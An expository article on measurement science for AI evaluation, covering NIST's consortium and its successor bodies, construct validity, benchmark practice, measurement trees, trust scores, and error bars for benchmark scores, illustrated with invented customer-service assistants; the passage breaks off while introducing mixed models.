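# Measurement science for trustworthy AI: assessing capabilities, building test environments and authenticating content

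## What a measurement science for AI is and why it was called for

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure well: what quantity one is after, what instrument responds to it, and how far off the result may be. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns the tests by which developers, buyers and governments judge AI systems, and how much weight those tests can bear. On 2 November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that looks after measurement standards, called for "a new measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI. The call appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. There NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited companies, universities and non-profit organisations to join a consortium with nine tasks:

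1. guidelines, tools and methods from which industry standards for safe AI can grow
2. guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially what could cause harm
3. secure ways of developing generative AI
4. testing environments, and access to them
5. methods for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and for machine learning that protects privacy
6. guidance and tools for authenticating digital content
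7. criteria for the skills of people who work with AI
8. research on how people understand and use AI
9. guidance on how the parties involved over an AI system's life depend on one another

NIST published the notice three days after President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), whose priorities it serves. The notice shows signs of haste, since it lists testing environments both under task 3 and as task 4.

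Capability benchmarks, testing environments and content authentication belong to different fields, roughly exam-setting, software engineering and forensics. NIST gave no argument for treating them as one subject, but a good one is that each needs a defined quantity, an instrument that responds to it, and a known measurement error.

An AI model is a program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. If a model solves 430 of the 500 problems in an arithmetic benchmark, the benchmark is the instrument, the reading is 86%, and the quantity being measured is presumably skill at arithmetic. The error is the difference between 86% and the score the model would have got on 500 other problems of the same kind, or on the same problems worded differently.

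An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or browsing the web. To test one, somebody has to build an environment with files, software, perhaps a network, and a program that scores the outcome. The whole environment is part of the measuring instrument, and faults in it can distort the score. A capable agent can score zero because a tool crashed, or a poor one can get full marks because the answer was in a file it could open.

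In authentication, the quantity being measured is whether a person or an AI system made a picture. The instrument may be a program that judges the picture itself or one that looks for a mark the generator left in it. It can err by calling human work AI-made or by missing AI-made work. Testers can count these mistakes by collecting pictures whose origin they know, an advantage that benchmark designers mostly lack.

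### The American bodies and their names

The documents use three names for one small office, which began as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST and had an associated consortium. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners and grew to about 280 members, but NIST shared no public record of its meetings or accomplishments. It is therefore hard to say what the consortium produced in its first two years.

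President Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025. A new order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. In June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Much of the testing work continued, with a narrower focus. CAISI was to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to examine foreign systems for hidden backdoors.

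The Action Plan followed in July 2025 (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It put NIST in charge of developing "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", so the project continued after the order that had prompted it was no longer in force.

The consortium's turn came on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. The announcement repeats the 2023 sentence about a new measurement science almost word for word, with one cut. In 2023 the aim was to promote "safe and trustworthy AI"; in 2026 it is to promote "the development and use of AI". Six task groups now do the work. They cover:

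- draft standards for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, NIST's collective name for checking AI systems)
- the annotation of AI risks
- gaps in evaluation methods
- the limits of generative AI in intelligence analysis
- documentation templates
- chemical and biological security

No group has content authentication or testing environments as its named subject, though NIST also runs evaluation programmes outside the consortium.

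The last change is in vocabulary. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The official reason, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order uses the existing definition of AI in US law, so the term's scope is unchanged. In *SI measurement and evaluation*, NIST therefore now counts the automated fingerprint matching of the late 1960s as SI. The new abbreviation clashes with metrologists' use of SI for the International System of Units. "AI" avoids this clash and is still the term in the statute.

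CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as the 2025 statement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists a CAISSI draft on measuring what AI adds to people's abilities, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

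### What "trustworthy" covers

NIST had said what it meant by trustworthy in January 2023, in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework names seven characteristics. A hospital program that reads chest X-rays can illustrate all of them:

- Valid and reliable: it finds the pneumonias that are there, and goes on finding them when the hospital buys a new scanner.
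- Safe: when it cannot read a scan, the scan goes to a doctor and does not come back marked "normal".
- Secure and resilient: a tampered image file cannot take the program over, and the ward can keep working if it goes down.
- Accountable and transparent: the hospital can find out which scans the maker trained it on, and knows who answers for a missed tumour.
- Explainable and interpretable: the radiologist can see which patch of lung led to the finding, and what the finding means for the patient.
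- Privacy-enhanced: nobody can get a former patient's records out of it.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not miss more tumours in women than in men.

Some of these characteristics are much closer to being measurable than others. A tester with enough confirmed diagnoses can count the pneumonias a program misses, but no test of the program can show who is accountable for a missed tumour, because that depends on the hospital and its contracts. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, a hospital that protects privacy by never recording patients' ethnicity can't easily check for ethnic bias. NIST accepts that each characteristic needs its own set of measurements and that the right ones depend on where the system operates. It has run hundreds of evaluations since the 1960s, mostly of accuracy and robustness.

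### What a kitchen scale has and a benchmark lacks

Metrology has a settled vocabulary for this, which a kitchen scale can illustrate. When a bag of flour is weighed, the quantity measured is the flour's mass and the instrument is the scale. The scale responds to the force of the bag pressing down rather than to mass itself, and its maker has worked out how to convert that force into grams. Most instruments measure indirectly in this way, and the conversion is only as good as the reasoning behind it.

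Calibration means comparing the instrument's readings with values that are already known. If a 500-gram weight reads 504, the cook knows to subtract 4 grams from readings in that range. The weight serves as a reference material, something stable whose relevant property a laboratory has already established. (Metrologists would call the weight a measurement standard and keep "reference material" for substances such as a powder of certified composition.) Uncertainty is the range of values that the cook could reasonably attribute to the flour, given the scale and the method, say 500 grams give or take 2. Traceability is the chain of comparisons that links the weight to the definition of the kilogram. The weight's maker compared it with a better weight, another laboratory compared that one with a better one still, and so on up to the definition, with a stated uncertainty at every step. Such chains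 let a cook in Oslo measure out the same amount of flour as the writer of a recipe in Lisbon.

AI testing has many instruments and the statistical methods to work out uncertainty, although testers do not always use those methods. It is weaker at defining what it measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". An announcement may, for example, present a score on maths problems as a finding about mathematical reasoning.

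Evaluators can calibrate a test when they know the correct answers independently of it. For example, they can measure a fingerprint-matching program's error rate by running it on pairs of prints known to come from the same finger or from different fingers. But no laboratory has a model with a known level of reasoning ability against which to check a new benchmark.

The nearest thing to a reference material is a set of test items that a trusted body prepares and keeps to itself. NIST moved in that direction in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The resemblance is only partial. NIST can vouch for the right answers to its items, but this does not establish how much ability a given score represents. Unlike brass weights, test items can also be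 spoiled by leaking into the data used to train later models.

Measurements of broad abilities have no traceability, because there is no unit for the chain of calibrations to end in. A score of 86% on one benchmark does not represent the same amount of any ability as 86% on another.

AI testing does not have to wait for a reference standard like the kilogram. School examinations and intelligence tests have no such standard either, and psychometricians, who study these tests, have found other ways to argue that a score means what its users take it to mean. In its 2023 notice, NIST asked for expertise in psychometrics as well as in AI metrology. That seems right, because most of the methods for a detector of AI-made pictures can come from fingerprint laboratories, while a test of reasoning is more like an exam.

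### Two statements of the need

Keller and colleagues wrote their post to set out which questions CAISI considers open. They list 21 under three headings. The first, validity, covers whether a test captures the concept it names (construct validity), whether results carry over to other settings and predict what happens after release, how to build and grade benchmarks, how to detect overlap between test items and training data, and when one AI model may judge another. The second is interpretation. Here they point out that some reports leave out error bars, many evaluations have no human baseline, and published results often lack the details that a reader would need to assess them. The third, measurement in the field, includes how to run a reproducible experiment on whether AI helps people carry out realistic laboratory work in biology, and how to measure the effect of safeguards on real-world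 outcomes.

The other statement came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and of several governments' AI safety institutes. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities for AI safety in *Singapore Consensus*, which has a short section on metrology. They judge that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. In their view, benchmarks and audits often measure test-taking quirks instead of real capability, reveal little about behaviour in actual use, and capture abstract concepts such as deception poorly. Methods from the insurance industry help where harm has a price, but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

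Song and colleagues also argue, more practically, that better measurement reduces the need for large safety margins. A developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If the measurement may be off by 15 percentage points, a cautious developer would act at a score of 35%. With an error of 3 points, the developer could wait until 47%. Poor measurement therefore matters even to people who think the risks are small, because it leads to precautions that more accurate measurement would have shown to be unnecessary.

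The two documents give different reasons for measurement. The CAISI document presents it as a help to American innovation, with examples that include productivity and medical diagnosis. The Singapore document presents it as a way to decide when a system has become too dangerous, so its list of things to measure includes deception and power-seeking. They largely agree on what is wrong with existing tests, and agreement between a US government office and an international group of safety researchers gives that view some weight. Still, both texts are research agendas by people who work in the field, and neither counts how many existing tests have the faults it describes, though Keller and colleagues say "many" do.

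## Turning trustworthiness into something that can be measured

Nobody can observe an AI system's robustness directly, so people infer it from how well the system answers particular questions, much as an examiner infers from a few sums that a pupil understands fractions. Social scientists call such an abstract quality a construct, and construct validity is how well a test measures it.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this way of thinking to machine learning. It argues that many of the harms blamed on automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in in the software. One example is software that selects patients for US programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, and many used the cost of care as a stand-in. But Black and white patients with similar needs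 had very different costs because they had unequal access to care. In one such model, analysed by Obermeyer and colleagues, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turned the idea into a procedure for generative AI by adapting a four-level framework that Adcock and Collier had developed in political science. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "robustness". The systematized concept narrows this to an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. Evaluators use that definition to build measurement instruments, such as test questions, scoring rules and instructions for human graders, and then apply the instruments to produce measurements. Errors can occur at every step, including when someone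 makes a claim from the measurements.

### Two definitions of robustness, two winners

Suppose an online furniture shop wants to choose the more robust of two customer-service assistants, Heron and Finch. (Both are invented, as are all the figures about them.) To the support manager, robustness means coping with customers who write with typos or in broken English. To the security officer, it means resisting customers who try to talk the assistant into a refund they are not owed, and to the engineer, it means working on days when the order database is slow. All of these meanings are part of the background concept of robustness.

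The shop decides to define robustness only in terms of wording, so a robust assistant is one that gives the right answer however the customer phrases the request. This definition leaves out trickery and slow databases, which is acceptable as long as everyone remembers the omission later. The shop writes 100 requests in 10 wordings each and collects 1,000 answers from each assistant. Two scores fit the definition. The average score is the share of all answers that are right, and the consistency score is the share of requests that the assistant gets right in every wording.

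| Assistant | Requests right in all 10 wordings | Requests right in 9 of 10 | Requests wrong in all 10 | Average score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Finch | 60 | 40 | 0 | 96% | 60% |

Finch has the better average score, and Heron is more consistent. More testing of the same kind would not settle which is better, because both scores come from the same answers. If staff have to deal with every wrong answer, Finch is the better choice, because it gives 40 wrong answers and Heron gives 100. Heron is better for a shop that wants customers with the same problem to get the same answer. Its failures are also easier to manage, because the shop could send those ten kinds of request straight to a person. One of the open questions that Keller and colleagues list is how to tell worst-case performance from average-case reliability, but the shop has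 to decide which of the two matters to it.

Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that researchers' disputes over competing formulas for fairness are really about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. This is one reason Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to finish defining what they want to measure before they build anything. A written definition lets the support manager argue about whether consistency matters, which would probably be impossible from a scoring script alone.

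In their view, machine-learning researchers often skip this step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, go straight from broad definitions to test material. The paid online workers who helped produce that material had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, including whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have the same problem. Someone has to decide whether a match must be 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long or 50 to count, and that choice can matter in a copyright dispute.

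### From the definition to the claim

Once the shop has a definition, it has to build a test, and the test can be flawed even if the definition is good. Engineers may invent typos that no customer makes. A scoring program that searches for the phrase "30 days" will mark "a month" as wrong.

The choice of requests matters as much. Wallach and colleagues point out that evaluators have to specify a population (all the cases they want to draw conclusions about) and a way of sampling from it. If the shop copies its 100 requests from the help page on its website, it will learn little about how either assistant handles a furious customer who has received only half a wardrobe.

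A measurement should also be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives nearly the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher, Tim Clifford, who had taught for more than 26 years. A model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching doesn't change that much in a year, so the model was presumably at fault. A consistent result may still be wrong, as when the program described earlier rejects "a month" every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using AI models as judges, treats random errors as problems of reliability and systematic errors as problems of validity.

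The last step is to state what the test supports. Finch answered correctly 96% of the time across ten wordings of 100 furniture requests. If its maker announced that Finch is "96% robust", that claim would be too broad, because nobody tried to trick Finch or tested it in other settings, such as a bank.

### Checking what a score measures

Robustness has no known value to check a score against, so evaluators have to combine several kinds of evidence to show that the score is valid. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds and stress that validity is a matter of degree, so no single check can establish it.

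Two of the checks need little more than careful reading. Face validity means that the test and its results look plausible. Content validity means that the test covers all of the construct and nothing else. People who know the subject are the best judges of content validity. Wallach and colleagues use the example of counting text that demeans social groups. Disabled people might point out that the evaluators' list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

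Two more checks compare the score with other scores. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct that we already have some reason to trust. That trust matters because measures can agree simply because they share a flaw. COMPAS, a program that rates how likely US defendants are to reoffend, uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Jacobs and Wallach expect its ratings to agree with those of other programs that do the same, but that agreement would not show that any of them measures reoffending accurately.

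Discriminant validity means that a score does not vary with things it is not meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that some measurements of mathematical reasoning rise and fall with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. The shop's average score has a similar problem. Heron fails its ten requests even in the plainest wording, so those failures come from missing information about the shop's policies rather than from rewording. If Finch gets all 100 requests right in the plainest wording, its score on the other nine wordings drops to 95.6%, while Heron's stays at 90%. Finch would then have the higher average because it has more of the policy information, even though only Finch's accuracy falls when requests are reworded. The consistency score has a milder form of this problem, since Heron loses ten points on it because of the same missing information.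 The shop may still use the average score to choose between them, but "accuracy across wordings" would be a better name for it than "robustness".

The remaining three checks look beyond the test:

- Predictive validity: the scores predict something outside the test, such as how often customers give up and ask for a person.
- Hypothesis validity: the scores bear out what people already know about the construct. If the shop knows that customers writing in a second language get worse answers, its test should show that too.
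- Consequential validity: this covers what happens because of the measurement. If the shop publishes its ten styles of rewording, makers may train for those ten and neglect the rest.

Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, but say the standard should rise with the stakes. They also concede that getting the field to adopt their framework would be a lot of work. They argue from examples and do not report a trial in which evaluations built this way predicted real outcomes better than ordinary ones. The reason to use the procedure is therefore mostly that it exposes mistakes like the shop's. That seems to me a fairly good reason, given that the procedure takes some meetings.

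### What 445 benchmarks look like

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of benchmarks for large language models, is the largest check on actual practice. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out those that clearly did not fit, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each. The questions covered the chain from the phenomenon (the review's word for the construct) to the task, the metric and the claim.

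Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. Some benchmarks (12.3%) took their items only from easily available data, and another 27.0% took some of their items from such data. Most (81.3%) scored at least some answers by exact matching, which can mishandle an answer such as "a month". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

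About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. This is a lenient count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design better captured users' intentions. Comparisons that could have exposed a benchmark's weaknesses were less common: 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.

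Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately if it has any.
2. Measure only the phenomenon. If a test demands a tricky answer format, test that skill on its own.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task. An exam designed for pupils without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it does not predict performance on awkward ones.
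4. If the items come from an older dataset, say so and report its weaknesses.
5. Prepare for contamination (test items turning up in training data), for example by keeping some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

They try the list out on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, which does well on several points. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them and reported variation between runs, but did no error analysis. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but that anyone who reads the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" needs to explain further.

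The percentages are less exact than the decimal places make them look. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, some of which are influential. Because the review counts good practices, its percentages show how often readers have no way to tell whether a benchmark is misleading. They don't show what share of benchmarks are misleading, since a benchmark that lacks a definition may still happen to rank models correctly.

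### Combining many measures

Even a careful shop ends up with separate numbers for wording, trickery and outages, and Keller and colleagues list how to combine results among their open questions. *Branching Out*, a NIST paper by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), proposes a measurement tree. The leaves are the raw data. Each node above them stands for a construct and summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, and the root gives the overall result.

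The rule each node uses to combine the values below it makes a large difference to the root. If the data points 1, 3, 2 and 2 are paired in that order and every node takes the average, both middle nodes are 2 and so is the root. If every node takes the maximum instead, the middle nodes are 3 and 2 and the root is 3. A published tree lets readers see which rule its makers used and work out what the root would have been under another.

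NIST (2025) used the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), described by Greenberg and colleagues, in the pilot of ARIA, its programme for testing AI with human users. CoRIx gives a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It draws on scripted tests, red teaming and trials with ordinary users, and in the pilot the overall score was the highest of the three. A meal-planning assistant scored 6.30 overall because it scored 6.30 on the scripted tests, although it scored 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 with ordinary users. An average would have given about 4.2. The high scores on the scripted tests also came from small samples, so a handful of annotations largely determined the overall score. A buyer who saw only the 6.30 could not have known any of this. Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the pilot's systems because the scores do not yet include any measure of uncertainty.

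They also prove a result about when one tree ranks above another, for trees with the same shape, the same rules and values that can be put in order. Under their definition, tree A is at or below tree B exactly when A's value is at or below B's at every node. This gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs can't be ranked. Heron and Finch are such a pair if the average score and the consistency score are on separate branches.

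A tree organises numbers once somebody has decided what to measure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August and open for comment until 6 October, covers the decisions before and after that step. An organisation uses it to design its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", which puts systems through "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts of interest. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

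Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The furniture shop might go through them like this:

1. Articulate and organize: the shop writes down that it wants fewer customers to need a second contact, and plans the evaluation around that.
2. Define and construct: it settles on the consistency score and writes the requests, wordings and scoring rules.
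3. Apply and measure: it runs both assistants through the test.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it puts the results together and asks whether they support buying Heron.

The stages resemble the steps in Wallach and colleagues' procedure, but start with the organisation's own goals. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, likes the flexibility but expects companies to turn the framework into a checklist anyway. He notes that NIST itself warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Flexibility can also make results hard to compare, because a supplier's good result in one shop's TEVV-Athlon may mean little to another shop that designed its own.

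### Should there be a single trust score?

A single number would be convenient for buyers and regulators who have to compare many systems. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) partly supports this, arguing that standardised metrics, such as a "Fairness Score", make results easy to quantify and compare. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) aims more ambitiously for a general theory of measurement for AI, with defined constructs and common scales. Perrier calls current evaluation a "wild-west" whose results nobody can properly compare, and notes that the mathematical tools of risk analysis need inputs whose scales have known properties.

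One part of the proposed theory specifies when numbers can represent a quality. Numbers can represent capability, for example, if they reproduce the relation "is at least as capable as", so that the more capable system always gets the higher number. This is possible only if the relation meets certain conditions. For instance, if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

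An average of grades depends on arbitrary labels unless somebody has shown that the steps between grades are equal. Suppose graders mark two assistants from 1 to 5 for courtesy and for security. The first gets 5 and 2 and the second gets 3 and 3, so their averages are 3.5 and 3. If the graders relabel the five security grades as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, the grades keep their order, but the averages become 3.5 and 4.5, and the second assistant now scores higher. Anyone who wants a trust score therefore needs something like Perrier's theory first. The theory is so far an outline, and Perrier does not ask for a single trust score. Perrier allows that complex capabilities may not reduce to a single measure, and that proving this for some property would be useful in itself.

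The opposing view starts with the definition of trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. It concludes that the field has concentrated on technical attributes at the expense of social ones, and that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". It also notes that writers use the word for both a property of the system and a person's perception of it. These can differ because people can misjudge how trustworthy an assistant is.

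If trustworthiness depends on the setting and the people, a universal score is hard to defend. But the furniture shop can still combine measurements into a score for its own use, because it knows its customers and can decide how much it cares about courtesy. Jacobs and Wallach think people can measure a contested construct as long as they state which understanding of it they are using. So I think the argument from context rules out a single combined score for everybody, but not one for a particular setting.

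A better objection is that an average lets high scores offset a low one, even when they do nothing to reduce the harm from that weakness. Suppose an assistant scores 95 out of 100 on six of NIST's seven characteristics and 20 on security, because most attackers can extract other customers' addresses from it. Its average is 84.3, which ranks it above a rival that scores 84 on everything. If the pass mark is 80, the assistant passes unless security carries more than a fifth of the total weight.

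It works better to set a minimum for each of the seven characteristics, publish the separate scores, and use an average, if at all, only to compare systems that meet every minimum. Using the lowest score as the overall score would reveal the leak, but it would give the leaking assistant the same 20 as one that is bad at everything. One poorly measured characteristic could also give a good system a low score, much as the small samples in the scripted tests drove the meal planner's 6.30. Somebody still has to choose the minimums, and a bank would presumably want a higher one for security than a furniture shop would.

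## How uncertain a test score is

Finch's average score of 96% came from the 100 requests that the furniture shop wrote. A different hundred would have given a somewhat different score, and the same hundred might have done so on another day. How far off a score may be depends on what it is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact items in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items.

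Suppose the shop tests a third invented assistant, Wren, on 200 requests, and Wren gets 78% right. The shop wants to know benchmark accuracy if the 200 requests are a complete list of the policies an assistant must state correctly, and generalized accuracy if they are a sample of what customers will ask next year. The best estimate of either is 78%, but generalized accuracy is less certain because the shop may have picked unusually easy requests.

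### Item variance and run variance

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a request correctly in one run of a test and wrongly in the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore splits the score on each item into the model's long-run success rate and a random deviation from that rate. Item variance measures how much the success rates differ between items. Run variance measures how much the results scatter around those rates, averaged over the items. A request that Wren gets right 90% of the time contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to that average, and one that it always gets right contributes 0.

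Say that Wren's item variance is 0.12 and its run variance 0.05. If the shop puts each of n items to Wren k times and averages all the answers, the random deviations partly cancel, and what remains of them has a variance of

(run variance) / (nk)

For benchmark accuracy that is the whole error, because the items are fixed. For generalized accuracy the items are themselves a random sample, and the average success rate of n sampled items has a variance of (item variance)/n. The two kinds of luck are independent, so their variances add up:

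(item variance) / n + (run variance) / (nk)

The square root of each expression is the standard error, the typical gap between the score and the true value. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| Items | Runs of each | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
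| 200 | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 | unlimited | 0 | 2.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

After one run, the shop can report a score of 78%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points for its own 200 requests and 5.7 points for requests in general. Ten runs reduce those margins to 1.0 and 4.9 points.

More runs can't replace more items because the item term does not contain k. Repeated runs measure more precisely how Wren handles these 200 requests, but they provide no information about requests the shop left out. If the shop can afford 2,000 answers, it learns far more about generalized accuracy by asking 2,000 different questions than by asking 200 questions ten times. Repeats still make sense when new items are expensive, for example because an expert has to write them. In an example of Miller's, with success rates spread evenly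 from 0 to 100%, two runs per item cut the error variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The shop needs at least two runs to tell the variances apart. A single run gives it only 200 right or wrong answers, with a total variance of 0.17. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, then gives a standard error of 2.9 points. That is correct for generalized accuracy but almost double the correct value for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the same mismatch in real results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

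Miller advises against reducing run variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. On a true-or-false test with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. The run variance disappears, but the item variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total error after one run is therefore unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The shop has also tested a setting that its customers may never use.

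### Comparing two models

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which model is better. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, evaluators still mostly report scores without error bars, and one model's scores in two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wren's scores in two runs of the same 200 requests would typically differ by about 2 points.

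Suppose a rival, Swift, answers the same 200 requests and has the same variances as Wren. If the shop treats the two scores as unrelated, it adds their squared standard errors and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the difference. But many of the same requests are probably hard for both assistants, so the shop can instead subtract one score from the other on each request and compute the standard error from those differences. This paired comparison reduces the squared standard error by twice the covariance of the success rates, divided by the number of requests. If the success rates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 2.7 points.

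Extra runs help more here than with a single score, because the subtraction has already removed most of the item variance. With ten runs of each assistant, the standard error is 1.7 points. A 5-point lead would then be clear, but after one run it could still be luck. Miller recommends doing this calculation before the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points, the shop would need about 1,300 requests with one run each, or about 500 with ten.

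### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each item is a separate draw from the population. Heron and Finch each gave 1,000 answers, but to only 100 requests, each worded ten ways. Treating those answers as independent gives Finch's 6-point lead in average score a standard error of 1.1 points, which makes the lead look overwhelming.

Heron, however, either knew a policy or didn't, and got all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. Its 1,000 answers give no more information than 100 would. A clustered standard error accounts for this. It starts from the ordinary error variance and adds, for every pair of answers in the same group, the product of their differences from the average score, with the sum divided by n². When the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, those products are mostly positive and the error grows. Heron's standard error rises from 0.9 to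 3.0 points, and the standard error of Finch's lead is also about 3 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly 0 to 12 points, so the shop can't be sure that Finch would keep its lead on other requests.

Real benchmarks have the same structure when several questions share one passage or when one question is translated into many languages. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the ratio was only 1.10, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each benchmark. Mistakes of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

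### Small tests

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results tend to follow. With few results, the approximation becomes inaccurate. An assistant that solves all 20 tasks in a test has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that failure is impossible. If it solves 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

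In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the reliability of confidence intervals based on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracy and counted how often the 95% intervals contained it. With 100 items, the intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%. They were less reliable on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular method that recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data, also gave poor results.

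The most demanding benchmarks are commonly this small because good items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention one with 15 competition maths problems and another with 75 machine-learning contests.

For a single model and independent items, the problem is easy to fix. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, accounts for the fact that accuracy can't fall outside 0 to 100%. For 20 successes out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 it gives 76% to 99%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely does about as well in the simulations. Standard software includes both, so evaluators have little reason to use the ordinary formula here.

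### Modelling all the answers at once

Keller and colleagues also try a method that is common in other sciences and rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). It describes every answer by every tested system with one equation. In a simple version, if p is the chance that a system answers an item correctly,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

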